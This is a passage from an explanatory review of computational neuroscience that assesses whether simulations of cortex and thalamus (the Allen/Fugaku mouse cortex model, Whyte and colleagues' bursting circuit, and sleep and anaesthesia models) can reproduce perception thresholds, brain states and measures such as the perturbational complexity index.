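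The full model took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, which is fast for a network of neurons with hundreds of compartments each. Neulite's *Publication* states that the simulation used the perisomatic model, so its dendrites, like those in the V1 model, should be passive. Only the compartment at the cell body has voltage-dependent channels to calculate, which helps to explain the speed. Because the dendrites lack these channels, no cell in the simulation can produce the dendritic spike that Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann recorded in single neurons.

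The model also has no thalamocortical loop. It contains only cortex, so any input that stands in for the thalamus can run in only one direction. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told the technology news site GeekWire that the mouse cortex has about 10 million of the brain's 70 million neurons, and that the long-term aim is to simulate all of them.

### The announcement and the caution

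The Allen Institute called the result a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" and said it would let researchers simulate Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy, or study cognition and consciousness. The Japanese research programme Brain/MINDS went further and described a "digital mouse brain" in its notice *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons* (2025).

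These descriptions are of resting-state activity, in which the network ran without a visual scene or a task. The announcements report the model's size, speed and data sources, but no score for how well its activity matches that of a mouse. The smaller V1 model was tested harder in this respect, since it had to respond to particular images.

Arkhipov was more careful than the press release, telling GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete ...". He listed plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input among the missing parts and said much better models would need far more data. In the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese team, also calls the work a first step.

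Epilepsy looks like the most realistic of the proposed uses, because a seizure is an electrical event that lasts seconds or minutes. Alzheimer's disease develops over months or years through changes in proteins, synapses and cells. The model includes none of these changes, and at its present speed, simulating one month of brain activity would take all of Fugaku more than two and a half years. The missing neuromodulators are a particular problem for the question of consciousness, because the theories all assume a waking state, which in animals depends on neuromodulators.

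Larger networks are already technically possible. Arkhipov says that a simulation of a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, although simulating one second of activity would take almost six hours if computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator for 100 trillion synapses, nearly 4,000 times as many as in the mouse model. Data are harder to scale up. Zanichelli, Arkhipov and colleagues point out that many different sets of parameters often fit even good recordings of spontaneous activity. To choose between these sets, experimenters need to disturb particular neurons in an animal and check whether the same disturbance has the same effect in the model.

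## Can a simulated loop between cortex and thalamus reproduce the threshold of perception?

In the Allen Institute's networks, the cortex sends nothing back to the thalamus, and the dendrites are passive. Whyte and colleagues simulated fewer than 200 neurons in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (2025), but their network includes layer 5 cells that can produce calcium spikes and a thalamus that controls how strongly those spikes affect the cell body. When they disturbed this circuit, its ability to detect a weak stimulus changed in the same direction as it does in mice. This suggests that such a circuit could set a detection threshold, but it is much weaker evidence about experience, because the researchers defined "awareness" by counting spikes.

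### Mice that report a touch

Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues (2016), in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, trained mice to lick when they felt a small deflection of a whisker. The deflections varied in strength, and some were too weak to notice. The mice's responses gave a psychometric curve, which shows how the chance of a response rises with the strength of the stimulus. During the task, the researchers used a microscope to measure calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the somatosensory cortex.

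The calcium signal rose with stimulus strength much as the mice's responses did. For touches near the threshold, it also predicted whether the mouse would respond (a hit) or not (a miss). Bursting recorded by electrodes next to the cell bodies similarly distinguished hits and false alarms from trials without a response.

The researchers then inhibited the apical dendrites with a drug, and the mice needed a stronger touch to respond. When the researchers instead excited the dendrites with light, a weaker touch was enough, but the mice also licked more often when there was no touch. Aru and colleagues suggest that these mice felt an illusory touch, an interpretation they call "bold but highly plausible". The extra activity could also have made the mice readier to lick without making them feel anything. Which of these happened cannot be determined from the hits and false alarms alone.

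*Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception* (Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) used mouse lines to study two classes of layer 5 neuron separately. Detection depended almost entirely on the apical dendrites of cells that project out of the cortex, the class that drives the higher-order thalamus. Inhibiting the posteromedial nucleus, the higher-order thalamic nucleus of the whisker system, also raised the detection threshold.

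Other experiments support a role for this nucleus but make that role harder to define. In *Posteromedial thalamic nucleus activity significantly contributes to perceptual discrimination*, suppressing the nucleus made animals worse at telling whisker stimuli apart, especially on harder trials. The effect depended on input from the somatosensory cortex, as expected if the two form a loop. But *The role of higher-order thalamus during learning and correct performance* reports that the nucleus's input to the cortex was strongest while trained mice were responding correctly, and that some of its axons were most active when the reward arrived. Apical dendrites also take part in reward learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites across Layers*. Some of the difference between hits and misses may therefore reflect the action or the expected reward.

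### A ring of cortex and ten thalamic cells

Whyte and colleagues arranged 90 layer 5 pyramidal neurons in a ring and paired each with an inhibitory basket cell. Adjacent positions on the ring represent preferred visual angles two degrees apart. Excitatory connections reach only near neighbours, while inhibitory ones reach farther. Each group of nine pyramidal neurons shares one thalamic cell, which receives their spikes and sends its own back to their apical dendrites.

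The cell bodies follow Izhikevich's two equations. The apical dendrite has separate equations for its voltage, which include a current that imitates the calcium channels. If the voltage $v$ stays constant, these equations and their published parameters give the current the dendrite must be receiving:

$$I(v)=37.3\,(v+70)-\frac{1200}{1+e^{-(v+38)/6}}$$

The current is in picoamperes and the voltage in millivolts. The first term is the current needed to overcome the leak and a slower recovery current, both of which pull the dendrite back towards −70 millivolts. The second term is the calcium-like current, which helps keep the voltage up and so reduces the input needed.

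Because the second term rises steeply around −38 millivolts, an input of about 600 picoamperes can hold the dendrite near either −50 or −25 millivolts. The higher voltage is a plateau potential, the model's version of a calcium spike. A brief push from a back-propagating spike can move the dendrite from the lower voltage to the higher one.

A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in input changes which stable states a system has. This dendrite has two:

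- Below 539 picoamperes, it has only its resting state. At 539, the plateau becomes possible as well, but the dendrite still needs a push to reach it.
- At 647 picoamperes, the resting state disappears, and the dendrite goes to the plateau without a push.

When the dendrite's voltage exceeds −30 millivolts, the program can change how the cell body resets after a spike. The voltage resets to −55 millivolts instead of −65, and the recovery variable increases by less, so the next spike comes sooner and the cell bursts.

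Thalamic input controls this exchange through a coupling probability between 0 and 1. Thalamic spikes raise the probability, and without them it halves about every 550 milliseconds. Whyte and colleagues based this slow decay on the metabotropic glutamate receptors that help couple real dendrites to their cell bodies. The probability sets both the chance that a spike at the cell body reaches the dendrite and the chance that a plateau switches the cell body to bursting. If the two events are independent, both happen 81 per cent of the time when the probability is 0.9, but only 1 per cent of the time when it is 0.1.

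### Two ways to raise the threshold

To imitate a whisker deflection, Whyte and colleagues injected current into one part of the ring for 200 milliseconds, at strengths from 0 to 350 picoamperes, while random input kept the whole network active. They then repeated the runs with a constant current that excited or inhibited the apical dendrites, or inhibited the thalamic cells.

| Change to the circuit | Threshold in mice and in the model | Main change inside the model |
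|---|---|---|
| Excite the apical dendrites | Falls | Dendrites are closer to the first bifurcation, so plateaus start more easily |
| Inhibit the apical dendrites | Rises | Dendrites are farther from it, so plateaus are rarer |
| Inhibit the higher-order thalamus | Rises | Coupling is less likely, so spikes and plateaus have less effect on each other |

Inhibiting either the dendrites or the thalamus reduced the share of bursting cells by a similar amount. This lowered the number of spikes and made a weak stimulus harder to detect. An experimenter could not distinguish the two mechanisms from the animal's behaviour alone, but every voltage in the model can be inspected.

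Whyte and colleagues compared the direction of each shift with the mouse results but did not fit the model to the mice's exact scores. The model detects strong stimuli almost every time, which they attribute to the lack of noise in its decisions. The thalamic result was partly built in, because the coupling rule already depends on thalamic spikes. The simulation still shows that this rule can shift a whole network's detection in a realistic direction, which does not follow from its effect on one cell.

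### From touch to binocular rivalry

Simulating binocular rivalry is a stronger test, because the circuit's designers did not take this behavior from the whisker experiments. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image, and a person's perception switches between them every few seconds although neither image changes. Whyte and colleagues kept the network's parameters the same and simulated rivalry by sending input to the cell bodies on two opposite sides of the ring.

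The side that first recruits its thalamic cells starts to burst, and its basket cells silence the other side. But each spike adds to a slow current that makes the cell harder to excite, which gradually weakens the dominant side. The silenced cells then escape inhibition and produce a few ordinary spikes. These spikes excite the thalamus, coupling increases, the cells begin to burst, and their side takes over. While a side is dominant, about 54 per cent of its cells are bursting at any moment, and the average coupling probability is 0.88.

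The times between switches had a skewed distribution like that of human observers, with many short periods and a few long ones. The model also followed two of the laws that the psychologist Willem Levelt proposed in 1965, in their modern form:

- If one image is stronger than the other, the main effect is that people see the stronger one for longer at a time. When the researchers weakened one input, the other side's average dominance rose from about 3 to 6.5 seconds, while the weakened side's fell to about 2.
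- If both images become stronger, perception switches faster. In the model, the rate rose from about 8 to 15 switches per minute between the second-weakest input and the strongest. At the weakest input, it rose slightly instead of falling further, and there are hints of a similar exception in human data.

A version with 2,000 cortical neurons and a more realistic share of inhibitory cells gave the same main results. Whyte and colleagues chose the fatigue current and connections to put the typical length of a dominance period in the human range, so that length is not independent evidence. The distribution of these periods and the response to changing stimuli are better evidence, but simpler models of rivalry, with point neurons and no thalamus, follow the same laws. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that equations for average firing rates alone could describe the switching, and that the switching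 does not strictly require thalamic control of bursting.

Their model adds predictions about experiments on particular parts of the circuit. Exciting the apical dendrites of the cells that represent one image should make that image dominate for longer, while inhibiting those dendrites or their thalamic partners should shorten its dominance. Inhibiting either part for both images should make perception switch faster. This last prediction is useful because it isn't obvious that a change that makes faint touches harder to detect should also speed up rivalry.

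Mice have too little overlap between their eyes' views for standard binocular rivalry, but they can be tested with plaids, two overlaid moving gratings that people see sometimes as one pattern and sometimes as two. Whyte and colleagues say no existing data could test their predictions about disturbing the circuit. They also predict that the activity of neurons in the pulvinar, a higher-order visual nucleus, should follow what the animal perceives instead of what is on the screen. Earlier recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people support this, but the same prediction follows from many theories that give the thalamus a role in perception.

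### Does the circuit work this way in an animal?

In the model, plateaus usually start when a back-propagating spike reaches the dendrite. But experiments in living animals suggest that such spikes have little influence on calcium in the apical dendrite, as Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*. They traced synapses from the first-order whisker nucleus onto ten layer 5 output neurons in rats and found them densest about 100 micrometres below the main branch point of the apical dendrite, close to where calcium spikes begin. They concluded from detailed simulations and experiments with light that direct sensory input can activate this zone and help the cell combine a touch with other inputs, including some that arrive earlier.

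The Whyte model has no first-order thalamus, so it cannot include this route. But Bast and colleagues recorded from anaesthetised rats, and 89 per cent of the responses were single spikes rather than bursts. They found another way to start a calcium spike, though the higher-order thalamus could still control the spike's effect on the cell body in an awake animal.

Timing is another problem. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* describes experiments in which feedback arrived too long after the sensory signal to fall within the narrow window for BAC firing. The model's slow coupling doesn't solve this, because it keeps the path between dendrite and cell body open for longer but doesn't store the sensory input.

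The return path through the thalamus is also simpler in the model than in an animal, because the model's thalamic cells receive no whisker signals. Real posteromedial cells receive these signals from the brainstem as well as spikes from layer 5, and *Convergence of Cortical and Sensory Driver Inputs on Single Thalamocortical Cells* shows that a passive touch usually makes them fire only if the two inputs arrive close together in time. *Corticothalamic Pathways From Layer 5* also lists as an open question whether real synapses between layer 5 and the higher-order thalamus transmit bursts faithfully.

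A slow thalamic effect on the cortex has better support. Zhang and Bruno (2019), in *High-order thalamic inputs to primary somatosensory cortex are stronger and longer lasting*, found that input from the posteromedial nucleus could keep layer 2/3 neurons excited for up to a second. Silencing the nucleus removed this lasting effect but not the initial response. However, the model leaves out layer 2/3 and couples other cells to the thalamus.

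The simulation also leaves out the core cells of the thalamus. In *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness*, Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2024) propose that matrix cells set perceptual thresholds while core cells maintain what is perceived. A network with only matrix cells can illustrate how they might set thresholds, but it cannot be used to test whether the two cell types divide these roles.

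### What the model counts as awareness

In the detection task, a program counted the pyramidal cells' spikes during the second after the stimulus and recorded a response if the count exceeded a criterion. Whyte and colleagues chose the criterion that gave the fewest misses and false alarms in the undisturbed network, and kept it for the other runs. Such a program is called an ideal observer because it makes the best possible use of the information it receives. In the rivalry task, the researchers counted an image as perceived if its cells fired at least 5 more spikes per second than the other image's cells for more than 250 milliseconds.

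The results did not depend on the exact cut-offs. Combining all possible criteria gave the same pattern in the detection task, and a wide range of thresholds worked for rivalry. But firing rate could still be the wrong thing to measure. Two networks that fire at the same rates would count as equally aware by these measures, even if the firing came from calcium spikes in one and stronger ordinary synapses in the other.

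Whyte and colleagues define perceptual awareness as gaining conscious access to perceptual content, which is close to Block's access consciousness. The model does not meet even that definition, because the researchers extract the count after the run and no part of the network uses it to report or act. A smoke alarm also has a threshold, and making it more sensitive produces more detections and more false alarms, but nobody takes this as evidence that it smells smoke. A mouse's lick is better evidence of experience because there are independent reasons to think that mice feel touches, such as their similarity to other mammals. Those reasons don't apply to the simulated network, even though it reproduces the mouse's detection curve.

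Even in animals, the link between dendrites and experience is difficult to test. *Apical amplification*, which defends a theory close to dendritic integration theory, calls direct evidence "extremely challenging" to obtain because experimenters would have to record the exchange between parts of a single neuron. The role of bursts is also unsettled. De Kock and colleagues could identify whisker touches from the bursts of thick-tufted layer 5 cells but not from those of other cell types. Bursts may therefore carry accurate information about a touch whether or not the animal is conscious of it.

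### Bursting and integrated information

Researchers can also measure a network's activity without testing whether an observer could detect a stimulus in it. In *A thalamocortical substrate for integrated information via critical synchronous bursting*, Munn, Müller, Aru and colleagues (2023) simulated a sheet of layer 5 neurons in which diffuse thalamic input controlled bursting. They then calculated an approximate measure of integrated information, which, roughly, compares what the activity of the whole network specifies with what its parts specify separately.

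The measure was highest when the thalamus made the cells burst in synchrony near a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of collective activity. In *The brain that controls itself*, Müller, Munn and Shine argue that networks near such a boundary can remain stable while adapting quickly, and that diffuse projections from below the cortex let the brain adjust its distance from the boundary. On this view, the thalamus could help integrate activity across the cortex as well as gate individual cells.

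This connects dendritic integration theory to integrated information theory more directly than a detection curve does. But *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* notes that the simulations imply only that the circuit transmits information well, not that it performs any particular function. Munn and colleagues' network had no stimulus to detect, and Whyte and colleagues did not measure integrated information in theirs. It is therefore still unknown whether the thalamic input that makes a network most integrated also makes it best at detecting a faint touch.

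## Can simulations reproduce waking, sleep and anaesthesia without a brainstem?

Whyte and colleagues' network had no equivalent of the brainstem, so they kept it active with random input. The large models of cortex lack a brainstem too. In a mammal, small groups of cells in the brainstem and the base of the forebrain keep the cortex awake, and when these cells become less active, the cortex falls into the slow rhythms of deep sleep. Simulations reproduce the electrical signs of waking and deep sleep quite well if the modeller changes a few parameters by hand. Anaesthesia is harder to reproduce, at least for theories that depend on dendrites, because the usual models of brain states either leave out the apical dendrite or include no way for drugs to change its link to the cell body.

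### What keeps the cortex awake

The arousal system consists of several small nuclei whose axons reach much of the forebrain. In the brainstem, the pedunculopontine and laterodorsal tegmental nuclei send acetylcholine to the thalamus, the locus coeruleus supplies noradrenaline, and the raphe nuclei supply serotonin. The hypothalamus supplies histamine, and the basal forebrain sends acetylcholine to the cortex.

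Stratton and Wiles (2015), in *Global segregation of cortical activity and metastable dynamics*, describe the route through the thalamus. The two tegmental nuclei excite the intralaminar nuclei, whose matrix cells project diffusely to the cortex. The cortex excites the reticular nucleus, which inhibits the intralaminar nuclei. The thalamus therefore drives the cortex less when total cortical activity rises and more when it falls.

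Several of these chemicals also make neurons easier to excite by closing potassium channels. Open potassium channels pull the voltage down, away from the firing threshold. Most simulations reproduce this effect without modelling its source. According to *Awake alpha bursting emerges as the dynamic working state* (2026), models of thalamic cells typically represent an arousal signal by lowering the potassium leak or the M-current, which is only one of the real signals' many effects.

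Stratton and Wiles used an even simpler substitute for the brainstem, a constant current into the model's intralaminar unit. Their network has 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory point neurons, with a single non-spiking unit for each of the two thalamic nuclei. Changing the level of the current moved the cortex between patterns that they compare to sleep, wakefulness and high vigilance. The current stays fixed throughout each run, whereas a real brainstem responds to the body and to the rest of the brain.

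### Hill and Tononi's switch between waking and sleep

Sean Hill and Giulio Tononi built the model that most later work on sleep refers to, and described it in *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (2005). It represents part of the cat's visual system. The Fields Institute's *Wakefulness and Sleep* gives its size as about 65,000 neurons and 6 million connections. The model has two cortical areas, each with upper, middle and lower layers, its own thalamic nucleus and its own section of the reticular nucleus. Signals travel in both directions between cortex and thalamus, and between the two areas.

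Plesser (2012), in *NEST spatial example*, shows how to build a simplified version in NEST, a program for simulating networks of spiking neurons. The cells of the primary area cover 8 degrees of the visual field. Each cell in the middle and lower layers receives input from a vertical or horizontal rectangle of thalamic cells, two wide and eight long, so one set of cells responds most strongly to vertical stripes and another to horizontal ones.

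The neurons have no dendrites, but they have more kinds of current than an ordinary point neuron. NEST's *ht_neuron* has four besides the leak: $I_h$, a low-voltage calcium current that helps thalamic cells burst, a persistent sodium current, and a potassium current that depends on sodium inside the cell. Both excitatory and inhibitory synapses come in fast and slow types.

In the waking mode, the model fires irregularly without a stimulus and responds selectively to visual patterns. Hill and Tononi found that increasing the potassium leak was enough to move it into sleep. The effect on a resting cell follows from the two leak currents:

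$$V_{rest}=\frac{g_{Na}E_{Na}+g_{K}E_{K}}{g_{Na}+g_{K}}$$

Here $g_{Na}$ and $g_K$ are the sodium and potassium leak conductances, and $E_{Na}$ and $E_K$ are their reversal potentials. Plesser uses a sodium leak of 0.2, reversal potentials of 30 and −90 millivolts, and a firing threshold of −51 millivolts for excitatory cortical cells. He reports that the potassium leak in the original paper ranges from 1.0 to 1.85. At 1.0 the cell rests at −70 millivolts. At 1.85 it rests at about −78, so its voltage must rise further to reach the threshold. The total leak also rises from 1.2 to 2.05, so a small steady current changes the voltage only about 60 per cent as much.

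A higher leak alone might be expected to silence the network. In this model it instead produces the slow oscillation, in which cortical cells alternate between an active "up" state and a silent "down" state:

1. Persistent sodium currents, which stay on after the voltage rises, can start an up state.
2. Synaptic input and the cells' own currents keep it going.
3. Potassium currents that build up with activity, together with synapses that weaken as they are used, bring it to an end.
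4. Connections between cortical cells keep the alternation in step across the network.

*Computational Modeling of Information Propagation during the Sleep–Waking Cycle* gives an equation for one such potassium current, in a model that averages over whole populations of cells:

$$I_{KNa}=\bar g\;\frac{0.37}{1+(38.7/[Na])^{3.5}}\;(V-E_K)$$

Here $\bar g$ sets the size of the current, and the sodium concentration $[Na]$ rises when the cells fire and falls as pumps remove the sodium. Doubling the concentration from 10 to 20 millimolar raises the fraction from 0.003 to 0.033. A long period of firing can therefore increase the current about tenfold and help end the up state. The current fades as the pumps remove the sodium, and the cycle can begin again.

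Activity also spreads less far in non-REM sleep than in quiet wakefulness. In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues stimulated people's premotor cortex with a magnetic pulse and recorded the response from the scalp. In quiet wakefulness, a first response after about 15 milliseconds led to a series of waves that reached connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep, the first response was stronger but died out quickly and did not spread beyond the stimulated area.

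The thalamus can keep sensory signals from reaching the cortex during sleep, and *Thalamocortical Oscillations in Sleep and Wakefulness* (1994) describes it as the first station where inhibition can block them. A magnetic pulse bypasses the thalamus by acting on the cortex directly, so something in the cortex or its connections must also limit how far activity spreads during sleep. In *Breakdown of Effective Connectivity During Slow Wave Sleep*, Esser, Hill and Tononi (2009) reproduced the reduced spread between areas with a successor model of more than 30,000 neurons.

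A realistic waking state requires more than the right anatomy. Plesser's simplified version keeps much of the original layout but uses a simpler neuron and fewer connections. Its activity oscillates about five times a second, unlike the full model's. The original is also difficult to copy exactly. In a mailing-list exchange with Maryada, Plesser says the 2005 description is partly incomplete and contains typing errors.

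### Separate chemicals for separate stages

An increase in potassium leak represents changes in several chemicals, although their levels do not always rise and fall together. Acetylcholine and histamine both decrease in non-REM sleep. In REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, acetylcholine returns to a high level while histamine stays low. In *Cellular and neurochemical basis of sleep stages in the thalamocortical network* (2016), Krishnan, Chauvette and colleagues modelled each chemical's effects separately to test whether different mixtures would produce different stages.

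Their network is small, with 500 pyramidal cells and 100 inhibitory cells in the cortex, plus 100 relay cells and 100 reticular cells in the thalamus. Lower acetylcholine strengthens the fast excitatory synapses in the cortex. It also increases the potassium leak everywhere except in the reticular cells, where it reduces the leak. Lower histamine changes the voltage at which $I_h$ opens in the relay cells and affects the leak. GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, sets the strength of inhibition. The levels below are percentages of the waking level.

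| Stage | Acetylcholine | Histamine | GABA | Activity in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | 100 | 100 | 100 | Sparse, irregular firing |
| N2 (light non-REM sleep) | 80 | 40 | 115 | Spindles of 7 to 15 cycles per second |
| N3 (deep non-REM sleep) | 50 | 30 | 130 | Slow oscillation of 0.5 to 1 cycle per second |
| REM sleep | 115 | 10 | 75 | Irregular firing with brief local rhythms |

Krishnan and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. To get spindles from the waking state, they had to lower histamine in the thalamus. This alone produced only scattered spindles, but lowering acetylcholine there as well made them resemble those of the full model. Changes confined to the cortex produced no spindles. Lowering acetylcholine in the cortex was enough to move the model from N2 to N3, while no combination of the proposed changes in the thalamus was. These results fit experiments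 in which the slow oscillation survives large thalamic lesions and appears in slices of isolated cortex.

Raising potassium leak has different effects in the two models. Hill and Tononi found that it was enough to start sleep, but when Krishnan and colleagues raised only the leak in their pyramidal cells, the network went silent. When they strengthened only the excitatory synapses, it became more active. They needed both changes to get the slow oscillation. Krishnan and colleagues started from light sleep and Hill and Tononi from waking, and the networks differ in many other ways, so neither result shows that the other is wrong. But a parameter change that produces sleep in one model may not produce it in another.

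The mixtures may also explain an apparent difference between species. In recordings from cats, spindles and slow waves grew stronger together during non-REM sleep, and most of the significant correlations in mice were also positive. In a human patient with electrodes on the brain, spindles were weaker when slow waves were stronger, with an average correlation of −0.26 across 42 sites. The model reproduced the animal pattern when acetylcholine in deep sleep fell to 75 per cent of its waking level, and the human pattern when it fell to 45 per cent. This predicts that acetylcholine falls further in humans, but the researchers did not measure it in the patient, and data from one person can't establish a difference between species.

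Calling the model's state "waking" makes it sound more suitable for theories of consciousness than it is. Its thalamic relay cells are mostly silent, so few signals can travel around the thalamocortical loop. The network looks awake because its cortical cells fire independently at realistic rates, and it returns to that activity after a brief thalamic pulse. Thalamocortical theories require a continual exchange of signals between the thalamus and cortex, which average firing rates and simulated brain waves do not measure.

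Later work used the same approach on a larger scale. In *Emergent effects of synaptic connectivity*, a thalamocortical model of the human brain goes from waking to sleep when the researchers more than triple the potassium leak in pyramidal cells and strengthen the synapses between them about 3.7-fold. They also strengthen inhibition and a slow current that lowers the voltage, and adjust the leaks in the thalamus.

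We cannot tell from a realistic rhythm which of these changes caused it. Bhattacharya, Patterson and colleagues (2014) used no neuromodulators in *Engineering a thalamo-cortico-thalamic circuit on SpiNNaker*. When they disconnected the reticular nucleus in a network of about 1,000 point neurons, the cortical rhythm came to resemble sleep in some respects, although its power spectrum still differed substantially from the real one.

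### Anaesthesia and the apical dendrite

According to dendritic integration theory, the important change under anaesthesia happens inside single cells. Suzuki and Larkum tested this in mice in *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2020). They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, to excite the far ends of the apical dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons. The light made the cell bodies fire strongly in awake mice, but the same light did not do so under anaesthesia.

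Ketamine, isoflurane and urethane all had this effect (*Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents*). Suzuki and Larkum could also decouple the dendrites without an anaesthetic, by blocking metabotropic receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine or by inactivating the higher-order thalamus. This suggests that coupling needs both thalamic input and the right chemical conditions in the cortex. If so, acetylcholine would both make cells easier to excite and help keep their dendrites coupled, and changing the potassium leak of a point neuron can imitate only the first effect.

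The experiment shows that anaesthesia and decoupling occur together, and that thalamic inactivation can cause decoupling, but it does not show that decoupling causes unconsciousness. According to *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, people under ketamine can be unresponsive and still have conscious experiences, as in REM sleep. If the same dose decouples the dendrites in people, decoupling cannot be sufficient for unconsciousness. Doses, accompanying drugs and species differ between the studies, so the conflict may disappear when someone measures decoupling and experience in comparable conditions.

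Krishnan and colleagues simulated propofol, an anaesthetic that prolongs inhibition through GABA receptors. When they only made each inhibitory response last longer, neither the slow waves nor the synchronised rhythm of 8 to 15 cycles per second appeared. Both appeared when they also lowered acetylcholine and histamine, as some evidence suggests propofol does. Earlier models had produced the faster rhythm with longer inhibition alone, so the need to lower these chemicals may depend on the model. The simulation imitates the brain waves of anaesthesia but not Suzuki and Larkum's result, because its neuromodulators change only the potassium leak, $I_h$, and the strengths of excitatory and inhibitory synapses, not the link between dendrite and cell body.

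Whyte and colleagues' network comes closer, because inhibiting its thalamic cells weakens the coupling. But this follows from the rule they chose, so the model illustrates Suzuki and Larkum's thalamic finding but cannot explain it. The rule also lacks a separate term for acetylcholine. A more demanding test would be to add the two kinds of receptor to a detailed model of a layer 5 cell, simulate a drug acting on them, and check whether input to the tuft loses its effect while input to the cell body keeps it.

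Anaesthetics have other effects that such a model would need to reproduce, and they may break the loop in several places at once. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that several anaesthetics synchronise the spontaneous activity of layer 5 pyramidal cells in mice, but not that of other cortical cell types. Krishnan's network has only one population of pyramidal cells, so it can't be used to test for this selectivity. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) describes how high concentrations of isoflurane shorten the response of thalamic cells to a whisker touch, so part of the sensory signal is lost before it reaches the cortex.

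### Complexity after a pulse

Massimini's experiment led to a number that clinicians can use with patients who cannot respond. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how varied and widespread the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. Researchers record the response with scalp electrodes and turn it into a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each place on the cortex and a column for each moment. A one means that the activity there was clearly above its level before the pulse. They then compress the table, much as a computer compresses a file, and correct for the number of ones. In its usual form,

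$$\mathrm{PCI}=\frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H},\qquad H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $L$ is the number of entries in the table, $c$ is the number of distinct patterns the compression finds, and $p$ is the proportion of ones. Suppose a table has 10,000 entries and a tenth of them are ones, so that $H$ is 0.47. With 150 distinct patterns the index is 0.42, and with 60 it is 0.17.

The value is low if the response stays in one place, because most rows are empty, or if it spreads everywhere in the same form, because the rows repeat each other. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* reports that researchers generally consider a patient unconscious below 0.31. Values near 1 would indicate random activity, and healthy wakefulness lies between these two values.

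Several groups have calculated the index in simulations of the whole cortex. These models replace the neurons of each region with equations for their average activity and connect the regions according to brain scans. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* varied adaptation, a current that grows with each spike and makes the next one harder to trigger. Neuromodulators reduce this current in the waking brain. As adaptation rose from 0 to 60 picoamperes in the simulation, the index dropped sharply between 40 and 60, where the simulated cortex changed from irregular activity to slow waves.

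Sacha and colleagues (2025) added some drug effects in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*. They ran 60 simulations for each of four conditions. They set adaptation to 5 picoamperes for waking and 120 for non-REM sleep. They shortened excitatory responses from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds to imitate drugs that block NMDA receptors, and lengthened inhibitory responses from 5 to 7 milliseconds to imitate drugs that enhance GABA receptors. The simulated brain responded less to stimulation in sleep and under both kinds of drug than in waking.

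However, both drug conditions also set adaptation to 30 instead of 5, so the altered receptors were not the only difference from waking. The NMDA condition also uses a single setting for all NMDA blockers, so it cannot represent both xenon, which leaves people unconscious, and ketamine, which can leave them dreaming.

Bossard and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of receptor-based model useful for tracing how a change in synaptic timing could alter activity across the cortex, provided that researchers check each step of the simplification. But they stress that a model can match large-scale recordings without identifying a unique molecular cause. They also point out that these models leave out signalling inside the cell, which is how metabotropic receptors work, and that "whole-brain" in this field usually means the cortex without the brainstem. Such a model can therefore include an anaesthetic's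 effects on synapses but not the decoupling that Suzuki and Larkum observed.

A high index in a model is weaker evidence of consciousness than the same value in a patient. Researchers chose the cut-off by measuring people whose state they could establish in other ways, for example by waking them and asking what they had experienced. It is reasonable to apply that cut-off to an unresponsive patient, who has the same kind of brain. A simulation provides no reports for calibrating the index, and its values change with the number of regions, the strength of the pulse and the noise that the modeller adds.

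The index's fall in simulated sleep is also less surprising than it looks. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* found that the index collapses in anaesthetised rats, and linked this to brief periods when neurons fall silent and interrupt the response. A modeller who raises adaptation until the cortex falls silent at regular intervals has therefore already introduced a likely cause of low complexity.

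*Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* applies the index to neurons grown in a dish, where few people would take a high value as a sign of experience. Even in models based on patients, the index separates the groups poorly. In *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*, a version of the index on a different scale averaged 130 in models of healthy people, 122 in models of minimally conscious patients and 116 in models of patients who were awake but unresponsive. Values varied so much within each group that a random healthy model would score higher than a random unresponsive one only about two times in three. These simulations help to explain why the index changes with brain state, but they do not make it a valid test of consciousness in programs.

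### Arousal in the large models

Researchers have studied arousal less in the largest simulations than in these smaller ones. Izhikevich and Edelman's published experiments do not include a switch between waking and sleep. Their equations would allow one, since a modeller can change a cell's resting voltage and threshold, but the modeller would have to find settings that keep a million neurons stable in each state.

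The Blue Brain team's first substitute for the brainstem was calcium in the fluid around the cells, together with a steady current into each cell body. In 2018 a group that included Srikanth Ramaswamy and Markram added acetylcholine to the 2015 circuit. They based its effects on published measurements of how it makes cells more excitable and weakens transmission between them, and did not adjust the network to produce a particular rhythm. Low levels gave slow, synchronised activity, and high levels gave faster, less synchronised activity. The direction of this change matches Krishnan's results, and the simulation includes far more cell types. But the experimenters set the acetylcholine level, and the layer 5 cells were not fitted to produce calcium spikes, so the simulation could not show whether acetylcholine restores apical–somatic coupling.

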